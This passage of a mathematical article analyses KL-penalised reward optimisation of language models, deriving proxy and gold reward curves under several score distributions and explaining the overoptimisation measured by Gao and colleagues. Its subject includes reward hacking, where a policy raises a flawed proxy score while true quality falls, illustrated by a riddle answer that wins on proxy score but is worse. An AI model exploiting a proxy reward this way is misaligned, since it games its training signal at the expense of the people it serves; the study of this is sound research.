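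The square-root scaling holds near the base policy, but the exact formula of Monteiro Paes and colleagues shows that no square-root law holds in general at larger KL. Near the base policy, the two divergences in the formula are almost equal, so their sum is about 2D. Since β is about σ/√(2D), the gain in expected reward, which is β times this sum, is about σ√(2D). Monteiro Paes and colleagues' claim that the formula disproves the scaling is therefore too strong.

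### The same function in large deviations

K* is known in probability theory as the rate function, and it appears in Harald Cramér's theorem of 1938. Suppose we draw n answers independently from the base policy and average their scores. By Cramér's theorem, for any m above the base policy's mean score, the probability of an average of m or more shrinks like exp(−nK*(m)) as n grows.

The upper bound in the theorem has a short proof. For any λ > 0, exp(λ · (sum of the n scores − nm)) is at least 1 when the average reaches m and positive otherwise. The chance of reaching m is therefore at most the expected value of this expression, which is exp(nK(λ) − nλm) because the draws are independent. Minimizing over λ gives the bound exp(−nK*(m)). In the example, the chance that 20 base-policy answers average 0.811 or more is at most exp(−20 × 0.252), or 0.65%.

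The KL of a tilted policy thus measures, per answer drawn, how unlikely the base policy is to reach the same average reward by chance. When a long run of base-policy answers does reach an average reward of m, the mix of answers usually resembles a sample from the tilted policy with that average.

Yang and colleagues apply this idea inside a single answer. They assume that the model draws each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens, so the reward per token of a long answer is an average of independent draws. The chance that the base policy writes an answer with the tilted policy's average reward per token then shrinks exponentially with length, at a rate equal to the tilted policy's KL per token. Finding such an answer by sampling from the base policy takes roughly exp(D) attempts, where D is the KL for the whole answer. Yang and colleagues prove that best-of-N with N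 = exp(D) and the tilted policy with a KL of D have asymptotically equal expected rewards as answers grow longer.

Both assumptions are unrealistic, because language models condition each token on the earlier ones and a reward model's score for an answer is generally not a sum over tokens. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) removes the first by extending the large-deviation result to models with memory. It also shows that the KL between the best-of-N policy and the tilted policy, divided by the answer's length, tends to zero. Sampling can't replace training at a high KL, because by the exp(D) estimate it needs about 400 samples per prompt to reach 6 nats and about 22,000 to reach 10.

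### Many prompts with one β

The results so far are for a single prompt, but the training objective is an average over many prompts with the same β, and each prompt x has its own function K_x(λ). Let K̄(λ) be the average of K_x(λ) over prompts. Averaging commutes with differentiation, so the average reward is K̄'(λ) and the average KL is λK̄'(λ) − K̄(λ). All the earlier results carry over to these averages. The slope of average reward against average KL is still β, the curve is still concave, and no policy with the same average KL has a higher average reward.

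Drawing the curve correctly requires averaging the prompts' points at equal β. Averaging them at equal KL gives a lower curve. Suppose two prompts have normally distributed scores with standard deviations of 1 and 3, and the average KL is 1 nat. If each prompt gets 1 nat, the gains are 1.41 and 4.24, an average of 2.83. With a shared β, the first prompt gets 0.2 nats and the second gets 1.8. The gains are then 0.63 and 5.69, an average of 3.16, which is 12% higher for the same average KL.

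The choice matters because researchers usually plot both reward and KL as averages over prompts. Yang and colleagues define the KL limit separately for each prompt, although they describe the usual plots as averages. Mroueh limits the average KL, as do Aouad and colleagues, which gives a single β. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also use one β for all prompts when they estimate the limiting curve. A trained policy could score above a limit computed with the same KL for every prompt, even without any error in the training or the measurements.

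Pooling the scores from all prompts into one histogram and computing K from it is also a mistake, because only the variance within each prompt contributes to the gain. Suppose easy and hard prompts are equally common, every answer to an easy prompt scores 5, and every answer to a hard prompt scores −5. The pooled scores have a standard deviation of 5, which would predict a steep proxy curve, but a policy can't gain anything because it can't change which prompt it receives. For small KL, the average gain is about σ√(2D), where σ² is now the average of the within-prompt variances and D is the average KL.

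### A ceiling on gold reward

Nothing in the argument that no policy lies above the curve required that r be the reward that the policy was trained on. The argument works for any score, including the gold reward g. For any policy q with a KL of D from the base policy, and any t > 0,

E_q[g] − E_π0[g] ≤ (D + ln E_π0[exp(t(g − mean))]) / t

where "mean" is the base policy's average gold reward. The lowest value of the right side over t is a ceiling on the gold gain. The ceiling depends only on D and on how gold reward varies among the base policy's answers. It applies equally to reinforcement learning, to best-of-N and to a policy trained directly on comparisons, whatever proxy they used. When some t gives the lowest value, the ceiling is the gold reward of the policy that tilts the base policy toward g itself, with t in place of λ. A developer who could optimize the gold reward directly would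 reach it.

If gold reward is normally distributed under the base policy with standard deviation σ, the logarithm equals σ²t²/2. The right side becomes D/t + σ²t/2, which is lowest at t = √(2D)/σ, so the ceiling is σ√(2D). Aouad and colleagues use this calculation for the KL part of their limit on gains in gold reward. Mroueh gives the same ceiling for sub-Gaussian rewards, for which the logarithm is at most σ²t²/2 for every t.

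For a distribution that is not normal, σ² in this formula is a constant large enough to satisfy the inequality, and it can be larger than the variance. If the scores in the three-answer example are taken as gold rewards, using their variance of 0.328 gives a ceiling of 0.406 at 0.252 nats, which is too low because the tilted policy gains 0.461. The smallest constant that works for positive t is about 0.493, which gives a ceiling of 0.498. When the scores lie between −M and M, Mroueh also derives the cruder ceiling M√(2D), which is 0.710 here after shifting the scores to −1, 0 and 1.

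A heavier upper tail raises the upper bound on expected reward. For distributions with tails that fall roughly exponentially, Mroueh adds a term proportional to D, which dominates at large KL. He concludes that no algorithm can exceed the square-root limit when the base policy's rewards are sub-Gaussian, and that exceeding it requires a base policy with a fatter upper tail. If gold reward is heavy-tailed, the logarithm is infinite for every t > 0 and the inequality gives no finite bound.

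The amount of preference data can set a second limit. Aouad and colleagues study a model in which every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward, each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, and an annotator compares M pairs of answers. They prove that no policy based on those comparisons can gain more than σ√(2 · min(D, ln(1 + 2pM))). The comparisons cover at most 2M answers and give no information about the others, so a policy can at best choose the highest-reward relevant answer among those compared. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the limit stops rising at a KL of 6.4 nats. This number is not a literal prediction, because a real reward model can generalize to answers that nobody has compared, but the result gives one reason why increasing the KL might stop raising the gold reward.

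Applying the inequality to −g gives a lower bound on the average of g. Lam notes that in the small-KL expansion the minimum has the same terms as the maximum, with the sign of the square-root term reversed. If gold reward is normally distributed, a policy with a KL of D can therefore have an average gold reward anywhere from σ√(2D) below the base policy's to σ√(2D) above it. That is 0.45 standard deviations in either direction at 0.1 nats and 4.5 at 10 nats, so the KL limit alone does not rule out a policy that stays within Ziegler and colleagues' higher target but gives answers far worse than nearly everything the base policy writes. Where a policy falls in this range depends on how gold reward varies with the proxy score.

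## Proxy reward curves for particular score distributions

Once we assume a distribution for the base policy's proxy scores on a prompt, K(λ) gives the whole proxy curve. Theorists mostly use distributions for which K has a simple formula. To compare curves, we can measure gains in units of σ, the standard deviation of those scores.

### Normal scores

Suppose the scores are normally distributed (Gaussian) with mean μ. The density is proportional to exp(−(r − μ)²/(2σ²)). Multiplying it by exp(λr) and completing the square gives another normal density with the same standard deviation and a mean of μ + σ²λ. The formulas are:

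K(λ) = μλ + σ²λ²/2

reward gain = σ²λ = σ²/β

D = σ²λ²/2 = σ²/(2β²)

Eliminating β gives the square-root law, which is exact here:

reward gain = σ√(2D)

With σ = 1, a penalty coefficient of β = 0.5 gives a gain of 2 at a KL of 2 nats, and β = 0.25 gives a gain of 4 at 8 nats. Halving β doubles the gain and quadruples the KL. The penalty term, β times the KL, is always half the gain. An optimum exists for every β above zero, and the gain grows without limit as β approaches zero.

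The tilt shifts the scores upward without narrowing their spread. At 8 nats, the average answer scores 4σ above the base policy's mean, a level that only about one in 31,600 of the base policy's answers reaches. The formula therefore depends on the scores staying normally distributed far beyond the range of a modest sample.

The reward gain for normal scores is also an upper bound for other sub-Gaussian scores. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) assumes only that rewards are sub-Gaussian, so Mroueh's bound of σ√(2D) on the gain applies, with σ as the sub-Gaussian constant. The penalized objective is then at most μ + σ√(2D) − βD. This bound peaks at D = σ²/(2β²), the KL of the optimal policy for normal scores, but the optimal policy for other sub-Gaussian scores can have a different KL. Its objective is at least as high as the base policy's, so its gain is at least βD. The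 gain is also at most σ√(2D), so the KL can't exceed 2σ²/β², four times the value for normal scores.

### Exponential and gamma scores

An exponential distribution with mean 1 has density exp(−r) for r ≥ 0, and its standard deviation is also 1. The average of exp(λr) is 1/(1 − λ) when λ is below 1 and infinite otherwise. Writing R for the tilted policy's expected reward, we get:

K(λ) = −ln(1 − λ)

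R = 1/(1 − λ)

D = R − 1 − ln R

The tilted scores are again exponential, with mean R. No optimum exists once β is 1 or less, and the reward grows very fast as β approaches 1:

| β | Expected reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.90 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 7.60 |
| 1.05 | 21 | 16.96 |

With exponential scores, lowering β from 1.1 to 1.05 more than doubles the KL, while with normal scores it would raise the KL by about 10%. A developer with exponential scores would therefore find it hard to reach a chosen KL by picking β in advance.

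Rearranging the formula for D gives the gain as R − 1 = D + ln R. The logarithm grows slowly, so the curve is nearly linear in D. Its slope is β, which stays above 1, so each extra nat adds more than one standard deviation of reward.

A gamma distribution scales the exponential case. With a whole-number shape k and scale θ, it is the distribution of the sum of k independent exponential scores, each with mean θ. Tilting the sum tilts each part equally. If ρ = 1/(1 − θλ) is the factor by which the tilt multiplies the mean, then:

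K(λ) = −k · ln(1 − θλ)

expected reward = kθρ

D = k(ρ − 1 − ln ρ)

For a gamma-distributed score with shape k and scale θ, an optimum exists only when the KL penalty coefficient β is greater than θ. Optimization then multiplies the scale by ρ = β/(β − θ), which raises the mean score by √k · (ρ − 1) standard deviations of the original distribution. At a KL divergence of 8 nats, the gain is 10.4 standard deviations for an exponential distribution (k = 1), 7.0 for k = 4, and 4.55 for k = 100. As k grows, the distribution approaches a normal one and the gain at 8 nats approaches 4.

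Mroueh's upper bound for tails of this kind is σ√(2D) + cD, where the scale parameter c is θ here. For exponential scores at 8 nats, the bound is 12, about 15% above the exact value of 10.4. Mroueh suggests aiming for a base model with such tails, but for a proxy score, a larger θ also raises the lowest β at which an optimum exists.

### Uniform scores

For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formulas are:

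K(λ) = ln((exp(λ) − 1)/λ)

expected reward = 1/(1 − exp(−λ)) − 1/λ

D = λ · (expected reward) − K(λ)

An optimum exists for every β above zero. For large λ the term exp(−λ) is negligible, so the reward is about 1 − 1/λ and K is about λ − ln λ. Then D ≈ ln λ − 1, and eliminating λ gives

expected reward ≈ 1 − exp(−(D + 1))

For proxy scores uniform on [0, 1], the mean score at a KL divergence of d nats is approximately 1 − e^{−(1+d)}, so each extra nat cuts the distance to the maximum score by a factor of about e. The approximation is good even at half a nat, where it gives 0.777 and the exact value is 0.774. The gain over the base policy's mean can't exceed 0.5, which is √3 ≈ 1.73 standard deviations of the base distribution, and it already reaches 1.56 standard deviations at 2 nats.

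Few reward models produce uniform scores, but any continuous score becomes uniform if we replace it with its percentile among the base policy's answers. For this reason, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) assume uniform scores in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* and argue that the assumption loses little generality. This is right for best-of-N sampling, which depends only on how the answers rank, but not for the tilted policy, because exp(λ · percentile) and exp(λ · score) weight the same answers differently. The uniform curve therefore describes a policy trained on percentiles, and the curve for a policy trained on the raw scores can be very different.

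On uniform scores, best-of-N is almost optimal. Its KL is ln N − (N − 1)/N when no two answers tie, and Mroueh shows that this formula is an upper bound when there are ties. For best-of-4 in the three-answer example, the formula gives 0.64 nats, while the actual KL is 0.46. Best-of-20 has an average reward of 20/21 (0.9524) at 2.05 nats, and the tilted policy at that KL matches it to four decimal places. Khalaf and colleagues also propose drawing a random number of answers, one plus a Poisson variable, and keeping the best. This method's KL is at most 0.007 nats above that of the tilted policy with the same average reward.

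### Binary rewards

Much recent training uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, for example when a program can check a mathematical result. Let p be the base policy's success rate and q the tilted policy's. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the formulas:

K(λ) = ln(1 − p + p · exp(λ))

q = p · exp(λ) / (1 − p + p · exp(λ))

D = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

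D is the KL divergence between Bernoulli distributions with success probabilities q and p. The tilt multiplies the odds of success by exp(λ). An optimum exists for every β above zero. As β approaches zero, q approaches 1 and D approaches its upper limit of ln(1/p). This limit is 0.69 nats when the base policy succeeds half the time and 2.30 nats when it succeeds 10% of the time.

The same β has very different effects on strong and weak base policies. Dymetman calculates the β needed for 90% success. A base policy that succeeds 10% of the time needs a β of 0.23, which gives a KL of 1.76 nats. One that succeeds half of the time needs a β of about 0.455, which gives a KL of 0.37 nats, and one that already succeeds 90% of the time needs no tilt. He therefore recommends thinking in terms of a target success rate. A developer can estimate the base policy's success rate p from a batch of samples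 and calculate the β that reaches the target.

The same issue arises among the prompts of a single run, because they share one β. At β = 0.23 the odds of success rise by a factor of about 81 on every prompt. A base success rate of 0.1% rises to 7.5% (a KL of 0.25 nats), 10% rises to 90% (1.76 nats), and 50% rises to 98.8% (0.63 nats). The optimal policy changes most on problems of moderate difficulty and does little for the hardest ones.

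The ceiling also gives a check on training. A policy can reach perfect success at a KL of ln(1/p) nats, so a policy with a higher KL has changed in ways that success didn't require. For example, a policy that always gives one memorized correct answer earns the full reward, but its KL can be far larger than ln(1/p).

Dymetman built a toy model in which this happens. The answers are sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and an answer is correct if its last token matches its first. The base policy succeeds about 35% of the time, so the ceiling is 1.05 nats. The trained policy conditions each token only on the one before it, so its choice of the last token can't depend directly on the first. At λ = 5, the best policy found put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At λ = 10, it put 97% on one sequence, which requires more than 1.5 nats given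 the example's probabilities. Success rose as the formula predicts, but the policy lost the variety that the exact solution keeps. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction for language models, whose architecture may also be unable to represent the exact solution.

### Why the curves start together and then separate

The table gives the gain in standard deviations at three values of the KL, with the limit on β in the same units:

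| Base-policy scores | Gain at 0.5 nats | Gain at 2 nats | Gain at 8 nats | Largest possible gain | Optimum exists for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | none | every β > 0 |
| Exponential | 1.36 | 3.51 | 10.4 | none | β > σ |
| Gamma, shape 4 | 1.17 | 2.72 | 7.01 | none | β > σ/2 |
| Uniform | 0.95 | 1.56 | 1.73 | 1.73 | every β > 0 |
| Binary, p = 0.1 | 1.32 | 2.84 | 3.00 | 3.00 | every β > 0 |

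For the binary reward, the 8-nat entry is the maximum, which it reaches at 2.30 nats.

At very small KL every curve follows σ√(2D), as the small-KL expansion showed. The curves separate at larger KL because the policy can draw on a rarer part of the base distribution. For example, a policy that keeps only the highest-scoring share s of the base policy's answers has a KL of ln(1/s), so a KL of D is enough to keep only the top exp(−D) share. That is the top 61% at 0.5 nats, the top 14% at 2 nats and the top one in 2,981 at 8 nats.

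The top 61% includes most of the distribution, so its average score is not far above the mean in any of these cases. The average score of the top one in 2,981 depends entirely on the upper tail. This group begins 3.4 standard deviations above the mean for normal scores, 7 for exponential scores, and just below the maximum of 1.73 for uniform scores. The tilted policy gets a higher reward than this cutoff policy at the same KL, but its reward must come from the same part of the distribution.

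The tail also determines which values of β have an optimum. As the score r rises, exp(λr) grows at a constant relative rate λ. The normal density falls at a relative rate of (r − μ)/σ², which eventually exceeds any λ, so the tilted density peaks and then falls. The exponential density always falls at a relative rate of 1, so if λ is 1 or more, the tilted density never falls and K is infinite. For heavy-tailed scores, the relative rate of fall tends to zero, so K is infinite for every λ above zero.

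The curve for a distribution with an upper limit can still start above the normal curve. A binary reward with a 10% success rate has a strong positive skew, and its curve stays above the normal one until about 4.5 nats. A binary reward with a 50% success rate has no skew, and its curve stays below the normal one throughout.

### What square-root growth in experiments supports

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported that reward-model scores rose roughly linearly with √KL during training. The researchers trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and the pattern was clearest when the largest reward model supplied the scores. They explained the pattern with a version of the small-KL argument in the previous section, which assumes no particular score distribution. They concluded that most of RLHF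 training stays in this small-change regime.

Those runs were not close to the penalized optimum. The penalty coefficient β was 0.001, and the KL was typically below 100 nats. If the base policy's scores were normal with a standard deviation of one point, the optimum at that β would have a KL of 500,000 nats. The plotted curves therefore show policies still in training, and comparing them with the tilted curve requires further justification.

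One such argument comes from an idealized form of training without a penalty. If the policy can represent any distribution, natural-gradient ascent raises each answer's log-probability at a rate equal to its score minus the current average score. After time t, the policy is exactly the tilted policy with λ = t. If the scores are normally distributed, its KL from the base policy is σ²t²/2. Gao and colleagues found that KL grew approximately quadratically with training steps when they used no penalty, but this is weak support because KL grows quadratically at first along any smooth path away from the base policy.

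The small-change explanation is also harder to accept for a KL of many nats, where the previous section found that the expansion fails. But an answer's KL is a sum over its tokens, so 20 nats over 200 tokens is only 0.1 nats per token. Each next-token choice may therefore change little even when the whole answer changes a lot. If the score were also a sum of many small, independent contributions from the tokens, it would be nearly normal, and the square-root law would hold well beyond one nat. A gamma-distributed score with shape 100 is an example. A reward model's score is not really such a sum, so this is only a plausible explanation for square-root growth.

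The 2022 researchers also guessed that the straight line might be an upper bound on reward at a given KL, which is true for sub-Gaussian scores but not for exponential ones. They also suggested that the straight part of the curve marks training that only concentrates the model on existing behaviors, rather than teaching it new skills. The closed forms count against this because the curve can bend without any new skills. A tilted policy only reweights answers that the base policy can already give, yet its curve bends upward from the line with exponential scores and flattens with uniform ones.

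The experiments rule out a large departure from the curve for normal scores. Between 2 and 8 nats of KL divergence, the gain in proxy reward doubles for normal scores, triples for exponential scores, and grows by only 11% for uniform scores. If trained policies stay near the tilted path, an approximately straight line against the square root of the KL divergence over that range is evidence against both exponential and uniform scores.

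Smaller departures from the predicted curve are harder to detect. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) plots the final reward-model score against KL for policies trained with many different penalty coefficients. The score did not rise steadily with KL, which the paper attributes to statistical noise in training. An exact optimizer would have produced a smooth, rising, concave curve. Best-of-N avoids this noise, but its curve against √KL isn't exactly straight even with normal scores. Best-of-10 earns 92% of the tilted policy's gain at the same KL and best-of-1,000 earns 94%, so the curve bends slightly upward. This may partly explain why a straight line fitted the best-of-N proxy scores of Gao and colleagues poorly, although they also saw the scores eventually grow roughly linearly in √KL.

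Sampling the scores directly is a better test of the distribution. Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 short texts from Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal, with a longer lower tail. The same reward model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens were heavier-tailed than a normal distribution, so the shape depends on the base policy as well as on the reward model. Each Llama text began with five random tokens, so the sample probably mixes many different openings, and the scores for a single prompt could be distributed differently. The sample also includes few texts in the region that matters at high KL. Only about five of the 16,000 fall in the top one in 2,981, the share that corresponds to 8 nats.

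Several kinds of upper tail therefore remain possible. For gamma-distributed scores with shape 100, the mean rises by 1.03, 2.14 and 4.55 standard deviations at a KL of 0.5, 2 and 8 nats. A square-root curve 10% above the one for normal scores matches all three values to within 7%, a difference that noise in training runs would hide. But the gamma scores have no optimum when β is below a tenth of a standard deviation, and their mean grows linearly with KL when KL is very large.

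The data-size experiments of Aouad and colleagues face a similar difficulty. They measured how the peak gold reward grows with the number M of preference comparisons, from 600 to 300,000. The best of M independent normal rewards grows as √(ln M), and the best of M exponential rewards as ln M, so comparing these two fits in effect tests whether the tail is normal or exponential. For their smallest reward model, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variance and ln M explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, the figures were 95.1% and 95.4%. Their larger reward models favored √(ln M) more clearly, and they leave other reward distributions to future work.

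Very rare answers can also change the exact optimum without affecting any measured curve. Suppose the scores are normal with σ = 1, except that the base policy has a probability of exp(−40), about 4 in 10¹⁸, of giving one answer that scores 20. No feasible sample would contain it. Tilting gives that answer a weight of exp(20λ − 40) and the normal part a weight of exp(λ²/2), which are equal at λ ≈ 2.1. As β falls from 0.53 to 0.43, the optimal policy's probability of giving this answer rises from 2% to 98%, and its KL rises to nearly 40 nats. Training at β = 0.43 would almost certainly never encounter the answer, so it would follow the normal curve to a gain of about 2.3 at 2.7 nats.

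## Gold reward along the same path, and the rise and fall measured in 2022

Each point on a gold curve would take many human judgments, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the gold standard instead. They fitted two formulas to their gold curves, one of which is a special case of the curve that the tilted policy predicts.

### The 2022 experiment

The gold reward came from a reward model with 6 billion parameters. The policy was usually a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations of instruction following. Gao and colleagues sampled 100,000 pairs of answers from the policy and labeled the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as the better one. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

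They then optimized against each proxy in two ways. One was best-of-N sampling with N up to 60,000, and the other was PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. Afterwards they shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, scaled the gold scores to a variance of one, and plotted the results against d = √D, the square root of the KL. These formulas fitted the rise and fall of the average gold score:

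best-of-N: gold gain = d · (α − β_fit · d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d · (α − β_fit · ln d)

The constants α and β_fit are fitted, and β_fit is unrelated to the penalty coefficient β. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β_fit), where the gain is α²/(4β_fit). (The caption of the plot of predicted peak scores gives α/(2β), which is the peak's position, not its height.) The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β_fit − 1), where the gain is β_fit · d.

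Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data up to N = 1,000, a KL of about 6 nats. When they later ran N up to 60,000, about 10 nats, the new points followed the curve. They also extrapolated the reinforcement learning formula from low to high KL, but only the best-of-N extrapolation was a prediction made before the data were collected.

The constants changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the proxy's parameter count, so larger proxies gave predictably higher peaks. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. In a post about the paper, Gao and colleagues wrote that they suspected there were deeper theoretical reasons for the formulas.

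### The slope of gold reward is a covariance

The expected gold reward of the tilted policy is

E_πλ[g] = Σ_y π0(y) · g(y) · exp(λr(y)) / Σ_y π0(y) · exp(λr(y))

Differentiating this fraction with the quotient rule gives

dE_πλ[g]/dλ = E_πλ[g · r] − E_πλ[g] · E_πλ[r] = Cov_πλ(g, r)

As the penalty relaxes, gold reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance of gold and proxy reward among the tilted policy's own answers. Setting g = r recovers the earlier result that proxy reward rises at a rate equal to its variance. Dividing one rate by the other gives the slope of gold reward against proxy reward:

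dE_πλ[g]/dE_πλ[r] = Cov_πλ(g, r) / Var_πλ(r)

The right side is the slope of the least-squares line that predicts gold reward from proxy reward, fitted to answers from πλ. Multiplying it by β gives the slope of gold reward against KL.

Gold reward therefore peaks where the covariance reaches zero. Beyond that point, the tilted policy's answers with higher proxy reward tend to have lower gold reward, so shifting more probability to them lowers gold reward. Proxy reward keeps rising because its variance is still positive. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) derives the same identity for a tilted distribution over prompts instead of answers and gives the same condition for proxy value to rise while true value falls.

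To apply the identity to the three-answer example, let A, B and C have gold scores of 0, 1 and −1. B is then the best answer, but the reward model wrongly ranks C first.

| λ | KL (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected gold reward | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.350 | 0.200 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 0.052 | 0.548 | 0.221 | −0.009 |
| 1 | 0.252 | 0.811 | 0.177 | −0.178 |
| 2 | 1.106 | 1.385 | −0.167 | −0.453 |

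At first the tilt takes probability mostly from A and gives much of it to B. Gold reward peaks at 0.2215 when the covariance reaches zero, at λ = 0.47 and a KL of only 0.045 nats. It falls back to the base policy's 0.200 by λ = 0.85 and approaches −1 as λ grows.

The peak comes early even though the proxy ranks A and B correctly and the base policy gives C only 5% of the time. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) starts from the same closed form, computes its KL and true reward, and treats the true reward of the limiting policy, at the far end of the path, as a good indicator of whether overoptimization occurs. In the example, the limiting policy always gives C.

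With many prompts and a shared β, the slope of average gold reward is the average of the covariances within each prompt, so differences between prompts don't contribute to it, as with the proxy curve. At the peak of the average curve, some prompts are usually past their own peaks while others are still improving.

### Only the average gold reward at each score matters

Answers with equal proxy scores keep their base-policy odds under the tilt, so the average gold reward at each score stays the same too. Let m(r) be the average gold reward, under the base policy, of answers with proxy score r. Then

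E_πλ[g] = E_πλ[m(r)]

This reduces the problem to one dimension. The gold curve depends only on the base policy's distribution of proxy scores and the function m. Khalaf and colleagues write true reward directly as a function of the proxy score, which loses no generality here, and study how many times such a curve can switch between rising and falling.

The formula also holds for best-of-N, which chooses among answers only by their scores. It can fail for a trained policy that has not reached the optimum, because training may change the relative probabilities of answers with equal scores.

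The average m hides large differences between individual questions, as an example from Gao and colleagues shows. They ran best-of-N on the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and recorded the winning answer at each N. At N = 10 the winner was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. From N = 100 to 1,000 it was an answer about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy score and a gold score of −0.34. At N = 30,000 it was an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions, and the gold score is itself the output of a reward model.

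### Estimating the peak from the base policy

Expanding the gold reward in powers of λ gives an estimate of the peak that uses only the base policy's answers. The coefficients are joint cumulants, which extend the variance and skewness to two variables. The first two are

κ_gr = Cov_π0(g, r)

κ_grr = E_π0[(g − mean of g) · (r − mean of r)²]

and the expansion is

gold gain = κ_gr · λ + κ_grr · λ²/2 + …

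The first cumulant measures whether higher-scoring answers tend to be better. The second is negative when answers with extreme scores tend to be worse than average. If κ_gr is positive and κ_grr negative, the first-order estimate of the peak comes from setting the derivative, κ_gr + κ_grr · λ, to zero:

λ at peak ≈ −κ_gr / κ_grr

D at peak ≈ σ² · κ_gr² / (2κ_grr²)

In the three-answer example, κ_gr = 0.080 and κ_grr = −0.096, so the estimate puts the peak at λ ≈ 0.83, well above the true 0.47. Including the next cumulant, −0.287, gives 0.48. The first-order estimate is good only if the peak comes at a λ small enough that later terms don't matter, and base-policy samples alone don't show whether it does.

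Substituting the earlier small-KL series for λ turns the expansion into a curve against KL:

gold gain ≈ (κ_gr/σ) · √(2D) + (κ_grr/σ² − 2κ3κ_gr/(3σ⁴)) · D

Here κ3 is the third cumulant of the proxy scores. With d = √D, this expression is a multiple of d plus a multiple of d². At small d, the gold curve of every exact tilt with well-behaved scores therefore approximately follows the form d · (α − β_fit · d), whatever the relation between gold and proxy. A good fit of this form at a small fraction of a nat would be little evidence about the reward model, but a good fit out to 10 nats needs a more specific explanation.

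### Three cases with normally distributed proxy scores

If the proxy scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the tilt shifts their mean to σ²λ = σ√(2D) and leaves their variance unchanged. The gold curve then follows from m.

The simplest case is a calibrated proxy, m(r) = r, so that answers with a proxy score of 2, for example, have an average gold reward of 2. Gold reward then equals proxy reward at every λ, and both curves follow σ√(2D). The equality holds for any distribution of proxy scores, as long as the proxy is calibrated at every score the policy reaches.

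Aouad and colleagues prove a stronger version. Suppose each answer's proxy score is its posterior mean, meaning its expected gold reward given all the comparison data. Then expected gold reward equals expected proxy reward for every policy that chooses answers using only those data, tilted or not. With such a proxy, the gold curve can flatten once the data can't improve the policy any further, but a larger KL budget never lowers it. Aouad and colleagues advise matching the budget to the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a larger budget risks overoptimization. Their theorem supports the claim that a larger budget is wasted, but a larger budget can lower gold reward only if the proxy isn't a posterior mean.

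Gao and colleagues recalibrated their proxies by rescaling each one's scores so that its predicted preferences matched the gold model's confidence on validation pairs. But multiplying every score by the same number only relabels the values of λ along the path, so a curved m stays curved.

If m(r) = a + br with b between 0 and 1, the gold gain is b times the proxy gain and never decreases. Gao and colleagues prove that this holds when the gold reward is normal and the proxy adds independent normal noise, with b equal to the gold reward's share of the proxy's variance. They conclude that the fall in their measured gold curves must have another cause.

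A fall requires m itself to turn down, at least where the policy ends up. The simplest such function is m(r) = br − cr², with b and c positive. The tilted average of r² is σ⁴λ² + σ², so

E_πλ[g] = bσ²λ − c(σ⁴λ² + σ²)

Subtracting the base policy's value, −cσ², and substituting σ√(2D) for σ²λ gives

gold gain = bσ√(2D) − 2cσ²D

This is exactly the best-of-N formula of Gao and colleagues, with α = √2 · bσ and β_fit = 2cσ². The joint cumulants beyond κ_grr are zero here, so the first-order estimate of the peak is exact. Gold reward peaks at D = b²/(8c²σ²), with a gain of b²/(4c).

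With b = 1, c = 0.25 and σ = 1, the gold gain is √(2D) − D/2. It peaks at 1 when D = 2 nats and returns to zero at 8 nats, where the proxy gain is 4. If gold reward is exactly m(r), its correlation with the proxy on the base policy's answers is 0.94. Only 2.3% of those answers score above 2, where m turns down, so checking the proxy on ordinary samples from the base policy could easily miss the fall in gold reward.

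When scores are normally distributed and m is smooth, the covariance equals σ² times the average slope of m over the tilted policy's answers. Gold reward therefore peaks when that average slope is zero. For the quadratic m, this happens when the average proxy score is where the parabola peaks.

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. In the quadratic model, this means that b/(cσ) was about equal for the two base policies. Nothing in the model explains why, and with only two sizes the match may be a coincidence.

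### Best-of-N on the same quadratic

The formula came from best-of-N data, so the match with an exact tilt isn't quite enough. Best-of-N gives a narrower spread of scores than the tilt does, because it keeps the maximum of N draws. To find its gold gain, we average m over the distribution of that maximum. With the same b, c and σ:

| N | KL (nats) | Proxy gain, best-of-N | Gold gain, best-of-N | Gold gain, tilt at same KL |
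|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.11 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 1.14 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 0.83 | 0.48 |

The curve d · (1.49 − 0.47d) matches all four best-of-N gains to within 2%, so a quadratic m and normal scores also give the form that Gao and colleagues fitted to their best-of-N data. The coefficients differ a little from the tilt's 1.41 and 0.5. At each KL, best-of-N earns slightly less proxy reward than the tilt but more gold reward, because its scores are less spread out, which helps when m is concave. Its gold gain peaks at about 1.19, compared with 1 for the tilt.

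This calculation shows that a single curved relation between gold and proxy reward, with normally distributed scores, is enough to produce the measured shape, but it doesn't prove that m was quadratic in the 2022 experiments.

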